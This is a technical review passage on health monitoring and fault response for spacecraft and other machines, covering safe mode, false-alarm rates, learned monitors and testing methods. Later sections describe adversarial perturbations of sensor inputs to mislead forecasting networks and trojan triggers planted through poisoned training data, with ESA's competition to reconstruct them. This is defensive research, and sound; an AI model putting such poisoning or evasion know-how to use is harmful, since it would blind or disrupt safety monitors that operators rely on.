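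Recovery usually starts with the least disruptive action. Remote Agent, an autonomous control program, flew in 1999 on Deep Space 1, a probe run by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* gives the example of an unresponsive camera. Remote Agent first turns the camera off and on again. If that fails, it makes a new plan that still achieves the mission's goals. If the problem is too serious, it stops and waits for help from Earth. SpaceDaily reported that in a test with a simulated stuck thruster, Remote Agent switched to a different set of thrusters.

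A recovery action that doesn't remove the cause of a fault can repeat indefinitely. DART was a NASA spacecraft designed to approach another satellite without human control. *NASA Releases Summary of DART Mission Mishap* describes how its computer kept detecting the same velocity error and resetting itself, which led to excessive thruster firings. A mismatch between the expected and actual position started the cycle, and a badly chosen setting for the relative weight of estimated and measured values kept it going. Software can break such a loop by counting its attempts and trying a different action after a few failures.

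### What safe mode costs

Safe mode is the last resort on most spacecraft. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) defines it as a state in which non-essential equipment is off and the craft has enough power, a stable temperature and a working command link. The database analysed in the paper covers 240 safe-mode entries from 21 interplanetary spacecraft and groups their causes under hardware, software, environment, operations and unknown, so a spacecraft can enter safe mode even when no part is broken.

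The outage can last much longer than the fault. It runs from entry into safe mode until normal operations resume, and includes the wait for the next scheduled contact, the investigation, the preparation of a fix and the time the commands take to travel. The spacecraft usually does no useful work during this period.

The loss is greatest for spacecraft with electric engines, which produce so little thrust that they may have to run for weeks or months at a time. The engines don't run in safe mode, so each day spent there can lengthen the journey and use up the mission's margins. Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), which summarises an earlier analysis of the same 240 events, puts the chance of entering safe mode within 200 days at 60%. If the risk were constant, 6% of spacecraft would get through 600 days without entering safe mode, and spacecraft would enter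 it about 1.7 times a year on average.

### When safe mode is dangerous

Safe mode is suitable only when the spacecraft can wait for instructions. A lander cannot wait during descent because it keeps falling. A spacecraft arriving at a planet must fire its engine at the right moment to enter orbit. If it waits for instructions, it flies past and may not have enough fuel for another attempt. In such phases, the software must respond to a fault in a way that keeps the manoeuvre going, such as switching to a spare computer or engine.

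Safe mode normally saves power by switching equipment off and generates more by turning the solar panels towards the Sun. It cannot generate more if the panels have failed or if the fault affects the wheels, thrusters or sensors that control pointing. Heaters and the radio receiver still need power, so the battery may run down while the spacecraft is in safe mode.

Safe mode can also malfunction. NASA's TOMS-EP satellite entered safe mode and turned correctly towards the Sun, but its software failed to finish switching to a controller that used very little fuel. Within about six hours, the satellite had used nearly all of its remaining 25 pounds of hydrazine.

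Whether a response is appropriate depends on what the spacecraft is doing. One of EO-1's rules triggers if the satellite starts to turn towards the Sun with its instrument covers open, because sunlight would damage the instruments. The same turn is harmless in Earth's shadow, so operators switch the rule off for turns made there and on again afterwards. Engineers would have to give a learned monitor information about the mission phase, or suspend its control in the same way.

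### How false alarms add up

Suppose software decides once an hour for a year whether a machine has a fault, which makes 8,760 decisions. If it raises a false alarm in 0.1% of healthy hours, it raises 8.76, or about nine, false alarms in the year. Suppose also that one real fault occurs and that the software has a 90% chance of detecting it. The expected number of correct alarms is 0.9, so the chance that a given alarm is real is about

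0.9 / (0.9 + 8.76) = 9%

If there is one real fault a year, ten out of eleven alarms are false, even though the software correctly classifies 99.9% of healthy hours. That is a high fault rate for a spacecraft. With one fault every ten years, only 1% of alarms would be real. If every false alarm triggered safe mode, a spacecraft that otherwise averages 1.7 safe modes a year would have more than ten.

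Requiring three alarms in a row, as EO-1 does, removes many false alarms but not all, because a stuck sensor or a long manoeuvre affects successive readings in the same way. If false alarms were independent, the chance of one in each of three given hours would be one in a billion. If each instead has a 50% chance of continuing into the next hour, a quarter of the nine false alarms a year last for three readings, causing 2.2 needless responses. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real then rises to 29%, provided that the software still detects 90% of faults, but the response to a real fault comes two hours later.

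### Choosing when to act

A 9% chance of a real fault may be enough to justify a response if missing the fault would be very expensive. Let p be the probability that the fault is real and F the cost of a needless response. Let M be how much worse a missed fault is than one that the software responds to in time. On average, an unnecessary response costs (1 − p) · F and an unanswered fault costs p · M. Responding is therefore the cheaper choice when

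p > F / (F + M)

This threshold depends only on the ratio of M to F, so engineers can set it by estimating how many needless responses they would accept to avoid one missed fault. They don't need an exact price for a spacecraft or a lost day of science.

*Prognostics and Health Management in Nuclear Power Plants* reports that an average plant in the United States or France loses at least $1.2 million in revenue per day of shutdown. If a needless shutdown lasts one day, F is at least $1.2 million, and the thresholds below use that minimum. For an alarm with a 9% chance of being real, the right choice depends on M, the cost of missing the fault. If M is $60 million, the threshold is 1.2 / 61.2, or 2%, and the plant should shut down. If M is $6 million, the threshold is 17%, and the plant should keep running while staff investigate. The two choices have the same expected cost when M is about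 $12 million.

The result depends on an accurate value of p. If a new operating routine raises the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%, the software raises about 88 false alarms a year, and the chance that an alarm is real drops from 9% to 1%. That is below even the 2% threshold, but software that still used 9% would keep shutting the plant down. Distribution shift can therefore make a response policy wrong even if the detector finds as many real faults as before.

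The formula also assumes that the response prevents the loss. Safe mode cannot save a lander during descent, so entering it then is not justified, however likely the fault is. For slow faults, M is the extra damage that occurs before people can respond, which may be so small that waiting is the best choice.

### Limiting what a learned monitor can do

The simplest safeguard is to limit the monitor to advising people, which also lets engineers test it during normal operations. Advice does not help when a fault develops faster than people can respond. Peters and colleagues expect such faults in habitats far from Earth, where maintenance decisions must be made on board without experts.

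Engineers could also let the monitor act within fixed limits. For example, they might allow it to switch off a science instrument for up to 90 minutes, but not to switch off a computer or enter safe mode. With nine false alarms a year, the spacecraft would then lose at most 13.5 hours of observations, compared with 27 days if each alarm caused a three-day safe mode.

The bounds must also limit the combined effect of many actions. Suppose each alarm may lower a wheel's maximum speed by 5% of its current value. One reduction does little harm, but after 20 alarms the limit would be 36% of its original value. The spacecraft might then be unable to turn quickly enough, even though every action was within the rules.

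A simple backup monitor can take over if the learned component makes a mistake. It switches to a known safe response when the machine approaches any of a few physical limits. Because it checks only those limits and does not have to estimate the machine's health, it is small enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.

The backup must act early enough for the response to work. Suppose a battery must never fall below 30% charge and can lose one percentage point per minute. The backup checks the charge once a minute, acts after three readings below a set threshold, and takes two more minutes to switch off equipment. Up to five minutes can pass between the charge crossing the threshold and the load falling, so the threshold must be at least 35%. Requiring another low reading makes false alarms less likely but raises the minimum threshold by one percentage point.

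EO-1 has two layers of this type, although neither uses machine learning. The main rules run on the central computer and can switch off equipment throughout the spacecraft. Backup rules run in the power subsystem and have looser limits, so they trigger only if the main rules fail to.

The backup cannot switch off equipment in other subsystems, so it triggers the main rule indirectly. If the battery voltage falls below 25.2 volts, the backup reduces the charging rate and sets the recorded battery charge to 50%. This value may be false, but it is in the range that triggers the main rule. Hayden and colleagues warn that this hidden link could cause unexpected and potentially severe behaviour if engineers manage it badly. The method also depends on the main rule still working. If the central computer's protection software has stopped, the backup can protect the battery only from within the power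 subsystem.

### When both monitors use the same sensor

A backup is useful only if it can work when the monitor it checks fails. Suppose a learned monitor misses a dangerously low battery 10% of the time and a simple backup misses it 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 0.1% of the time.

Now suppose both monitors read the same charge sensor, which has a 2% chance of being stuck at 60%. As the true charge falls to 25%, both monitors still receive 60%, so neither acts. The chance that both miss the problem is

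0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 2.1%

This is about 20 times the previous figure, and the sensor accounts for nearly all of it. Even a perfect learned monitor would reduce the total only to 2%.

If the sensor is stuck at 20% instead, both monitors call for a response although the battery is healthy. Both alarms come from the same wrong reading, so their agreement does not confirm a fault. EO-1's backup rule reduces this risk by using the battery's voltage instead of its recorded charge, as long as the software does not calculate the charge from the same voltage measurement.

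### Model-based software in flight

Model-based software, such as Remote Agent and Livingstone 2, reasons from engineers' descriptions of the spacecraft instead of learning from past telemetry. Of the four systems in the table, only Remote Agent could control a spacecraft.

| Software | Type | What it could do | Time in use | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent on Deep Space 1 | Model-based | Plan tasks, command equipment and recover from faults | About a day, then 6 hours, in May 1999 | It did not switch off the engine |
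| Livingstone 2 on EO-1 | Model-based | Diagnose faults in the instruments and data recorder | At least 143 days, from 2004 | Two false alarms |
| SESAM on OPS-SAT | Learned | Detect anomalies in a few parameters | Under test in 2023 | Fast detection proved difficult |
| ATHMoS on the ground | Learned | Report anomalies to engineers | Since 2022 | False alarms, especially for discrete data |

*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how engineers gave Remote Agent goals, such as running the ion engine for at most 12 hours, instead of detailed commands. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, and a second program, the executive, broke the schedule into commands. A third program, an earlier version of Livingstone, compared the commands with sensor readings to work out the state of each component. When it found a fault, it looked for a repair that would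 let the plan continue. Remote Agent controlled the engine, the camera, navigation, pointing and a set of power switches.

The first run began on 17 May 1999. Remote Agent handled a simulated failure of a camera switch by making a new plan, took navigation images and started the engine. The next morning, engineers noticed that it had not switched the engine off. Two parts of the executive were deadlocked, each waiting for a signal from the other, because the code lacked a protection against the two interfering with each other. The deadlock depended on which part ran first, and it had never occurred on the ground, where the two parts had competed to run first thousands of times.

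The spacecraft was in no danger, and engineers could still send Remote Agent direct commands to gather information before they stopped the experiment. The experiment had met about 70% of its objectives by then. The same error during orbit insertion could have ended a mission.

The team wrote a correction within hours, but the project chose not to upload it because there was too little time for testing. Instead, the engineers designed a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives and prepared a procedure in case the deadlock returned. The deadlock did not return, but a message about the engine's state was lost before it reached Remote Agent, which then had a wrong estimate of that state. The error turned out to be harmless, and regularly repeating the measurement would have prevented it.

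Bernard and colleagues report that the two runs met all the validation objectives. The objectives covered functions such as planning and recovering from simulated faults, so Remote Agent could meet them and still leave an engine running. The experiment shows that model-based software could operate a spacecraft, but about 30 hours is too short to measure how often it would fail. The two serious problems came from the timing of the program's parts and from a lost message, not from the descriptions of the spacecraft. A learned controller would be exposed to both problems.

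Livingstone 2 ran for longer but only diagnosed faults and did not repair them. It received commands and telemetry, predicted how each command should change the instruments, and looked for faults that would explain any difference. The team tested it on 17 scenarios, mostly with simulated faults, and it passed 16.

The satellite made about 15 observations a day during the 143-day trial, but no real fault within the software's scope occurred. The trial therefore measured false alarms but not the ability to detect real faults. The software raised two false alarms, or about five a year, and each could have caused a needless response if the software had been in control.

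Both false alarms occurred because information about commands was missing or late. In the first, the data recorder changed state after a command that Livingstone 2 did not receive. In the second, the processor was fully loaded, and the message that an instrument had power arrived about 0.3 seconds before the message that the command had been sent. With no command to explain the change, the program reported a fault. Hayden and colleagues say that it behaved correctly given the information it received, which is fair, but an automatic response to either alarm would still have been unnecessary.

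### Learned monitors in orbit and on the ground

ESA's OPS-SAT carried several of the first learned monitors. ESA reports that one of them reached an accuracy of 0.957, a precision of 0.929 and a recall of 0.897 on a test set of real OPS-SAT telemetry. These figures imply that about 25% of the test samples were anomalous and that the monitor raised a false alarm on 2.3% of the normal ones. If only 1% of samples were anomalous, its precision would drop to 28%. That may be good enough for advising people, but if the spacecraft responded automatically to every alarm, about seven in ten responses would be unnecessary.

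The French space agency CNES tested another monitor, SESAM, which was meant to detect anomalies quickly on board OPS-SAT. It combined a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data, with a clustering method. *Applying ML to Satellite Ground Segment Operations* (2023) reports that engineers trained SESAM on the ground and then uploaded it. *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations* (Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues, 2025) reports that fast on-board detection proved difficult.

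They have more experience with ATHMoS, a monitor that the German Aerospace Center uses on the ground for two radar satellites. Once a day, ATHMoS compares the latest data for each of more than 1,000 parameters with a model of the past year and a model of the past month. It gives an anomaly high priority only if the deviation continues across overlapping windows of data, which reduces the effect of isolated errors.

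According to its developers, ATHMoS found all the relevant anomalies in the period they analysed, so they now focus on false alarms. Some came from its own smoothing method, which distorted the ends of each data window. Others came from counters, and from readings such as fuel consumption that should only rise but fluctuate slightly because of noise. Engineers can mark a false alarm as normal behaviour, but the software needs several similar examples before it stops reporting them. On the ground, the developers could find and correct these problems over three years without any risk to the satellites.

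The developers plan to test a real-time version on a small satellite, CAPTn-1, with launch scheduled for 2026 and the evaluation of onboard processing for 2027. *Lightweight Open Source On-Spacecraft Machine Learning With mlpack and F Prime* (2026) describes another prototype, which runs inside an existing flight software framework. The prototype detected every anomaly its developers physically created on real hardware, but these were only a few situations chosen in advance.

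Another learned monitor shows how the choice of alarm rule depends on the response the alarm triggers. In *Hera AI FDIR*, Voldrich, Luschykov and colleagues (2025) present a network that monitors the four reaction wheels of Hera, ESA's asteroid probe. They trained it on data from the first four months of flight, which contained no real anomalies, so they had to create artificial ones for the tests. Running the monitor on the spacecraft's second processor core was still a future goal.

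The monitor combines the network's result with a measure of the network's confidence and a conformal test, which checks whether the prediction lies in the expected range. The researchers compared two rules for raising an alarm. The "reckless" rule raises one only when the network and the conformal test both signal an anomaly. The "cautious" rule raises one when either signals an anomaly or when confidence is low, so it misses fewer anomalies but raises more false alarms.

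These names make sense if an alarm sends a message to an engineer, but the "cautious" rule may be the more dangerous one if an alarm triggers safe mode during a critical manoeuvre. Agreement between the network and the conformal test is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate monitors, because the test is applied to the network's own predictions. The monitor is also unsuitable for very fast faults, since it uses only one reading every 640 seconds.

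### Turbines and reactors

A wind turbine can enter a safe state more easily than a spacecraft can. It can turn its blades out of the wind and stop, losing only the electricity it would have produced. Martinez and colleagues compared tests using three years of recorded data, without controlling any turbines. If turbines had stopped at every trigger from the two most sensitive tests, most of the stops would have been needless. After such a stop, an offshore turbine that needs a technician to restart it could stand idle until the weather allows a boat to reach it.

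Nuclear plants have a more demanding safe state because a reactor still produces heat after shutdown and needs cooling. *Prognostics and Health Management in Nuclear Power Plants* predicts that some new reactors will operate at remote sites with fewer maintenance staff, which would increase the need for automatic monitoring. The review treats autonomous decisions as an eventual goal. At the time, US operators still did most maintenance of active parts, such as pumps and valves, on a fixed schedule. One projection in the review puts the possible savings from health management at more than $1 billion a year across the older US plants, but detailed cost-benefit analyses for specific plants did not yet exist.

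## Testing before launch and during operation

Engineers need evidence that health software works before they let it act without an operator. They have to gather most of that evidence before launch, when they can still inspect the machine and change the design. No single test is enough, because each leaves out something the software will encounter in flight.

### Splitting recorded data

Engineers usually start with recorded data, training a model on one part and testing it on the rest. The result is useful only if the test data are as unfamiliar to the model as real telemetry will be.

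Many studies cut sensor records into short overlapping windows and divide the windows at random between training and test sets. If each window has 30 readings and starts one reading after the previous window, neighbouring windows share 29 readings. With 80% of the windows in the training set, 96% of the test windows have at least one immediate neighbour there. A model can then score well by memorising the neighbour and its label. This is data leakage, meaning the model has information in the test that it would not have in service.

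*Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) removes the overlap between training and test windows by cutting the data into longer chunks, assigning whole chunks to training or testing, and only then cutting windows inside each chunk. It scales the sensor values using the training chunks alone. Data can still leak if chunks from the same engine end up in both sets, because the model can use patterns specific to that engine.

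Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, argue for splitting bearing data by physical bearing, so that no bearing appears in both the training and test sets. Each bearing has its own quirks, so a model can otherwise learn to recognize the bearing from its vibration signal and recall the label. They cite earlier studies in which accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 40–60% under stricter splits.

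Part of that drop could come from training on fewer bearings, since some were held back for the test. Vieira and colleagues therefore kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test set. The model still did worse on bearings that were not in the training data than on new signals from bearings that were, so leakage had inflated the scores.

The mistake is common. One review that they cite found it in 40 of 41 studies using the popular Case Western Reserve University bearing dataset, and another found rigorous splits in only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024. The Case Western data include only one healthy bearing configuration, so nobody can train on one healthy bearing and test on another. Vieira and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking a separate yes-or-no question about each fault type, which lets a bearing with a damaged outer ring serve as a negative example for inner-ring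 damage. The data still cannot be used to measure how often a model would raise a false alarm on a new healthy bearing.

*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) discloses a less obvious leak in its own method, which learns an engine's normal behaviour from the first fifth of its cycles. An engine that will last 200 cycles gets a window of 40, and one that will last 300 gets 60. The window can't be set this way in service because nobody knows an engine's total life in advance. Using a fixed number of cycles for every engine would solve the problem.

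The table compares four ways of splitting data.

| Split | Test data | What a good result supports | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random windows | Neighbours of training windows | The model can fill gaps in records it has seen | Later data and other machines |
| By time | Later data from the same machine | The model copes with the ageing and seasons in the test period | Later ageing and other machines |
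| By unit | Machines absent from training | The model works on other machines of the same kind | Unfamiliar faults |
| By fault mode | A fault absent from training | The model copes with that particular new fault | Every other new fault |

A spacecraft needs more than one of these splits. Kotowski and colleagues split the ESA-ADB telemetry by time and use training periods of different lengths to imitate mission phases, but two very different satellites are too few for a useful split by unit. The Delft experiment split its data by fault mode, training on worn compressors and adding worn fans in the test. Such a split suits a detector, which only has to flag unusual behavior, but not a classifier with a fixed list of faults.

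### How many faults a test needs

A clean split does not make up for a shortage of faults. Suppose a detector finds all n faults in a test and the faults are independent. If its true miss rate were p, it would have a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of finding them all. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector catches all 118 anomalies in ESA-ADB's Mission 1, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 2.5%. For the 31 anomalies in Mission 2, the bound is 9.2%. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 faults with no misses, about two and a half times as many as Mission 1 provides, or 473 faults if the detector misses one.

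These figures are optimistic because the anomaly counts cover whole missions, and a detector trained on the first half of a mission can be tested only on the second. Mission 2 has nine anomalies in its second half, so a detector that finds all nine could still have a miss rate of 28%. Similar anomalies also aren't fully independent. Mission 1's events, including the rare nominal ones, fall into 22 classes. If a detector finds either every event in a class or none, the test gives at most 22 independent results, and the upper bound on the miss rate after a perfect result rises to about 13%.

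The bound does not cover new fault modes, because the calculation assumes that future faults come from the same mix as the test faults. If 5% of future faults are of a new kind that the detector always misses, and it misses 2.5% of the others, its total miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.025, or 7.4%. Testing it on more of the old faults can reduce only the second term.

Engineers can use the test data to estimate roughly how common new kinds of anomaly are. If six of 118 anomalies were each the only one of their kind, the standard Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next anomaly is of a new kind at 6/118, or about 5%. But the estimate assumes that the future resembles the past, which is doubtful for an ageing machine, and it doesn't measure whether the detector would notice the new fault.

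### Injecting faults

Fault injection means introducing faults on purpose to see how the system responds. Engineers can inject as many faults as they have time for, but they have to choose which ones.

Testers can choose faults from an analysis of how the design could fail and from the records of earlier missions. The list should include sensor faults, and combinations such as a worn bearing with a drifting temperature sensor. Severities should range from harmless to total failure, so that testers can find the smallest fault the detector can catch. Each fault also needs several starting times, because a detector that works in steady sunlight may fail during an eclipse or a manoeuvre. For example, testing eight faults at five severities, with five starting times in each of six mission phases, takes 1,200 runs. Testers can measure the false alarm rate with runs that contain no faults.

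Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm. Whether a delay is acceptable depends on how long recovery takes. Suppose a fault drains a battery by one percentage point a minute, from 80% to a minimum safe level of 30%. If recovery takes 10 of those 50 minutes, the alarm has to come within 40. Even with a median delay of 12 minutes, at least one fault in 20 gets its response too late if the slowest 5% of alarms take 44 minutes or more. Engineers should therefore report the share of runs in which the response came in time, and count undetected faults as late instead of leaving them out.

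SensorFault-Bench injects faults into recorded telemetry, which takes little effort and keeps the real noise and gaps. However, the other recorded values do not change in response to the fault. If engineers add 3 °C to a tank's recorded temperature, the recorded heater power stays the same, although a real thermostat would have reduced it. This mismatch might make the fault easier to detect than it would be in flight.

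A simulator lets the controller respond to a fault, so engineers can follow the fault through to recovery. But it includes only the behaviour that its designers thought of. Simulated friction may rise smoothly, for example, while friction in Kepler's wheel 4 jumped between two levels for years. A simulator can also add regularities that real hardware lacks. JAXA's simulated valves started from an unrealistically stable state, which the winning models learned to use.

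Tests with real hardware find other errors. Engineers can connect the flight computer to a simulator that sends it telemetry, which exposes timing and processor-load problems. Livingstone 2 raised one of its false alarms because two messages arrived in the wrong order on a fully loaded processor. Breaking real components is even more realistic, but few projects can afford to break many. A test on Earth also differs from flight, because air cools electronics that would run hotter in a vacuum, and gravity changes how a bearing carries its load and how the lubricant moves. Some errors still appear only in flight, such as the deadlock that stopped Remote Agent from switching off the spacecraft's engine.

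After launch, engineers can measure part of the gap between simulation and flight by running the commands from a healthy week of flight through the simulator and comparing the detector's scores on the simulated and real data. If 1% of simulated windows exceed the alarm threshold but 4% of flight windows do, they should expect four times as many false alarms as they predicted from the simulator. They cannot use this comparison to judge how realistic the simulated faults were, because the week contained no faults.

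Injected faults also do not count towards the 299 real ones. If a detector catches all 1,200 injected faults and the runs are independent, its miss rate is below 0.25%, but only for faults like those the engineers chose to inject.

### Scoring a forecast by when it becomes useful

Tests of remaining useful life forecasts need different measures. The root mean square error averages forecast errors over a machine's whole life, but operators mostly want to know how long before failure they can rely on a forecast.

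The prognostic horizon answers this directly. It is the time between failure and the earliest forecast from which all later ones stay within a fixed distance of the true RUL. Engineers usually set that distance as a share of the machine's total life. A stricter measure, α–λ accuracy, compares the error with the life that remains at the time of the forecast:

|predicted RUL − true RUL| ≤ α · true RUL

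Here α is the accepted relative error, and λ is the point at which engineers apply the test, from 0 at the first forecast to 1 at failure. The permitted error therefore shrinks as failure approaches.

Suppose a reaction wheel fails on day 200, and software makes its first forecast on day 100. The horizon allows an error of 10% of the wheel's life, or 20 days, and the α–λ test uses an α of 20%.

| Day | λ | True RUL | Predicted RUL | Error | Limit for horizon | Limit for α–λ test |
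|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 140 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 125 | 0.25 | 75 | 100 | 25 | 20 | 15 |
| 150 | 0.5 | 50 | 65 | 15 | 20 | 10 |
| 175 | 0.75 | 25 | 33 | 8 | 20 | 5 |
| 190 | 0.9 | 10 | 14 | 4 | 20 | 2 |

From day 150 on, the errors stay within 20 days, so the horizon is 50 days. Every forecast still fails the α–λ test because it is 30% to 40% too long. A team that needs a month to prepare for operating without the wheel might accept these forecasts. They are too inaccurate for a team that plans to use the wheel until its last week, because on day 190 the software predicts 14 more days when only ten remain.

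For models that predict a probability distribution, engineers can require a minimum share of the probability to lie within the limits. Either way, they can calculate the horizon only after the machine has failed. A horizon from ground tests is therefore an estimate for other machines, and it is uncertain when there are few run-to-failure records. The shortest horizon in the test is often more useful than the average, since the wheel on a spacecraft may be one whose failure the model predicts late.

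### Testing the compressed model

Engineers often have to shrink a network to fit a spacecraft's computer. The smaller network is a different model, so the original's test results do not apply to it.

Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, measured the difference on the six-channel subset of ESA-ADB's Mission 1. They compared three kinds of detector. The first forecasts telemetry and applies a threshold to the forecast errors, as Telemanom does. The second classifies windows of telemetry directly, and the third converts each window into images and classifies those. For each kind, they tried more than 50 smaller designs and chose one that balanced validation loss against the number of calculations.

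| Detector | Recall | Precision | F0.5-score | Memory (RAM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 72.3% → 61.6% | 99.8% → 99.9% | 92.7% → 88.8% | 2,043 → 59 KB |
| Direct classification | 36.9% → 16.9% | 95.3% → 91.1% | 72.4% → 48.5% | 1,606 → 122 KB |
| Image classification | 43.1% → 32.3% | 50.2% → 99.1% | 48.6% → 70.1% | 8,193 → 1,024 KB |

Compression cut the forecasting detector's memory use by 97% and its F0.5-score by only four points. That score gives more weight to precision, which hardly changed, so it doesn't reflect most of the loss in recall. The recall figures correspond to about 47 of the 65 events in the test half for the original detector and about 40 for the compressed one. The published scores do not separate anomalies from rare nominal events, so the seven lost events could be serious or harmless.

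Compression also unexpectedly made the image classifier far more precise and cut the direct classifier's recall by more than half. The search used validation loss because it is quicker and more stable to calculate than a detection score, but nothing in the search protected recall.

The memory figures are estimates from profiling software, not measurements on a flight computer. They also leave out the forecasting detector's threshold step, which processes data in batches and needs additional computation. Goetze and colleagues list tests on a satellite such as OPS-SAT as future work.

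### Radiation and flipped bits

Their study did not test radiation, which can flip a bit in a computer's memory and change one of the network's weights until the software reloads it. The effect depends on which bit flips. In the common 32-bit number format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes the weight by 0.00000006. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent changes the weight to 1.7 × 10³⁸.

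Such a large weight can turn the forecast into infinity or NaN ("not a number"), the code for an undefined result. Infinity would probably cause a constant alarm. NaN is more dangerous because, under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, it is never greater than any threshold. A detector that raises an alarm when the error exceeds a threshold would therefore stop raising alarms, and the spacecraft would appear healthy.

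Radiation flips fewer bits in a smaller network. If one in ten million bits flips each day and each weight takes 32 bits, the original forecasting network, with about 317,000 weights, has about one flip per day. The compressed network, with 29,000 weights, has one every 11 days, or about 34 a year. One flip in 32 hits the highest exponent bit, so this happens about 12 times a year in the original network and once a year in the compressed one. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers would limit the damage further, because the worst single flip changes a weight by only half its range.

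Engineers can test this on the ground by flipping random bits in a copy of the network and repeating the detection test. If 299 random flips cause no wrong or missing alarm, the earlier formula gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of flips are harmful. To include errors in the processor as well as in stored weights, engineers have to run the computer in a particle beam.

These tests should include the safeguards the spacecraft will use in flight. Error-correcting memory can repair single bit flips, and software can regularly compare the weights with a protected copy. A rule that treats NaN as a detector fault requires almost no computation.

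### Worst-case changes to the input

Tests that use random faults and bit flips rarely include the input that would mislead a model most. Researchers can search for that input with methods first developed to study attacks on image classifiers.

Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics*, applied two of these methods to networks that predict the RUL of turbofan engines in the C-MAPSS dataset FD001. The simpler method calculates how the model's error would respond to a small change in each reading. It then moves every reading by the same amount ε in the direction that increases the error:

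x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J)

where J is the model's error and ∇ₓ J is its gradient with respect to the readings. The iterative method takes 100 smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and keeps every reading within ε of its original value.

With ε set to 0.3 on the normalised sensor scale, the single-step method raised the root mean square error of three networks by 194% to 234%, and the iterative method raised it by 394% to 451%. The LSTM's error rose from 5.8 cycles to about 19 with the single-step method and 32 with the iterative method. On one engine, the altered data kept another network's estimate almost constant for more than 100 cycles, so the engine would have looked healthy while it was wearing out.

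An attacker would not need access to the exact model. Mode and Hoque altered data to mislead a convolutional network, then gave the altered data to a different type of network, whose error rose from 5.8 to 24.1 cycles.

An adversarial test shifts sensor readings in the direction that increases the model's error. A real attacker would need a way to change the readings before they reach the model, such as a device on an aircraft's data bus. The test shows how sensitive the model is in the worst case, which is much worse than ordinary noise. For example, a linear model with 14 sensors and 80 time steps has 1,120 inputs. If all have equal influence and every reading shifts by ε in the harmful direction, the total effect is 1,120 times that of shifting one reading. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about √1,120, or 33, times that of shifting one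 reading. A large error in this test therefore doesn't predict how the model will behave when sensors become noisy.

### Hidden triggers in forecasting models

An attacker could also tamper with the model itself. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations*, point out that regular retraining gives an attacker repeated chances to add false telemetry to the training data. The model can then learn to respond to a hidden pattern, called a trigger. In the worst case, a trigger that makes the model keep predicting a fault could send a spacecraft into safe mode repeatedly.

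Ordinary tests do not find triggers, because the model behaves almost normally until the trigger pattern appears. ESA therefore held a public competition from May to August 2025 to develop methods for reconstructing triggers. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026) report the outcome in *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*.

The organisers trained a clean model on three channels of ESA-ADB's Mission 1. They then made 45 copies and retrained nearly all of them, each on data containing a different trigger. Each trigger was 75 samples long, or 12.5 hours at one sample every ten minutes. When a model's trigger appeared in its input, the model repeated the trigger's shape in its forecast. The organisers altered only one-thirtieth of the data to achieve this.

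Teams received the clean model, the retrained copies and the length of the triggers. Their score was the average error in the reconstructed trigger, as a share of the trigger's range. The best of 217 teams scored 0.044, compared with 0.150 for the organisers' own method and 0.173 for submitting no trigger. Only half of the teams did better than submitting no trigger.

The winning method used the fact that the models copy their triggers. Let f(X) be the forecast for telemetry X, and let δ be a guess at the trigger. Adding the guess to the telemetry changes the forecast by

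G(δ) = f(X + δ) − f(X)

For the true trigger T, this change is approximately T. The winner could therefore keep replacing its guess with the change that guess produced. This works only from a good starting point, which the winner found by trying 35 simple shapes, such as steps and waves, and improving the best one by gradient descent.

The result is encouraging but covers an easy version of the problem. The search took 13 hours for 45 models, and it would take longer if the length of the trigger, the delay before the response or the number of triggers were unknown. The replacement step would also fail if a trigger caused a response of a different shape. The competition included one model without a trigger to check for false detections, and 170 teams handled it correctly. The second-placed team did so by setting the answer to zero by hand after its search failed to settle. One clean model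 is far too few, because by the formula above, a method that passes this test could still be wrong on up to 95% of clean models.

An expert must also judge any reconstructed pattern. Kotowski and colleagues note that an apparent trigger may be a harmless response to a manoeuvre or a new sequence of commands. Their methods give the expert a specific pattern to examine, which is more useful than a warning that the model may be unsafe.

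### What formal verification can prove

All these tests use a limited number of inputs, whereas formal verification proves a statement about every input in a defined set, even an infinite one.

Take a tiny network that measures the disagreement between two temperature sensors, x₁ and x₂, with readings scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. A quick method calculates the range of each part separately. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so each of the two terms lies between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. That range is too wide to prove the claim. An exact method considers two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second term is zero, and if x₂ is larger, the first term is zero. In both cases y is at most 1, so the claim is true for all possible readings.

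Every unit of this kind can double the number of cases. The forecasting model in the trigger competition has 16,384 such units, which gives up to 2^16,384 cases. Verification software can rule out most of these without examining them, but large networks may still be impractical to verify exactly, so a compressed detector is a better candidate for exact verification.

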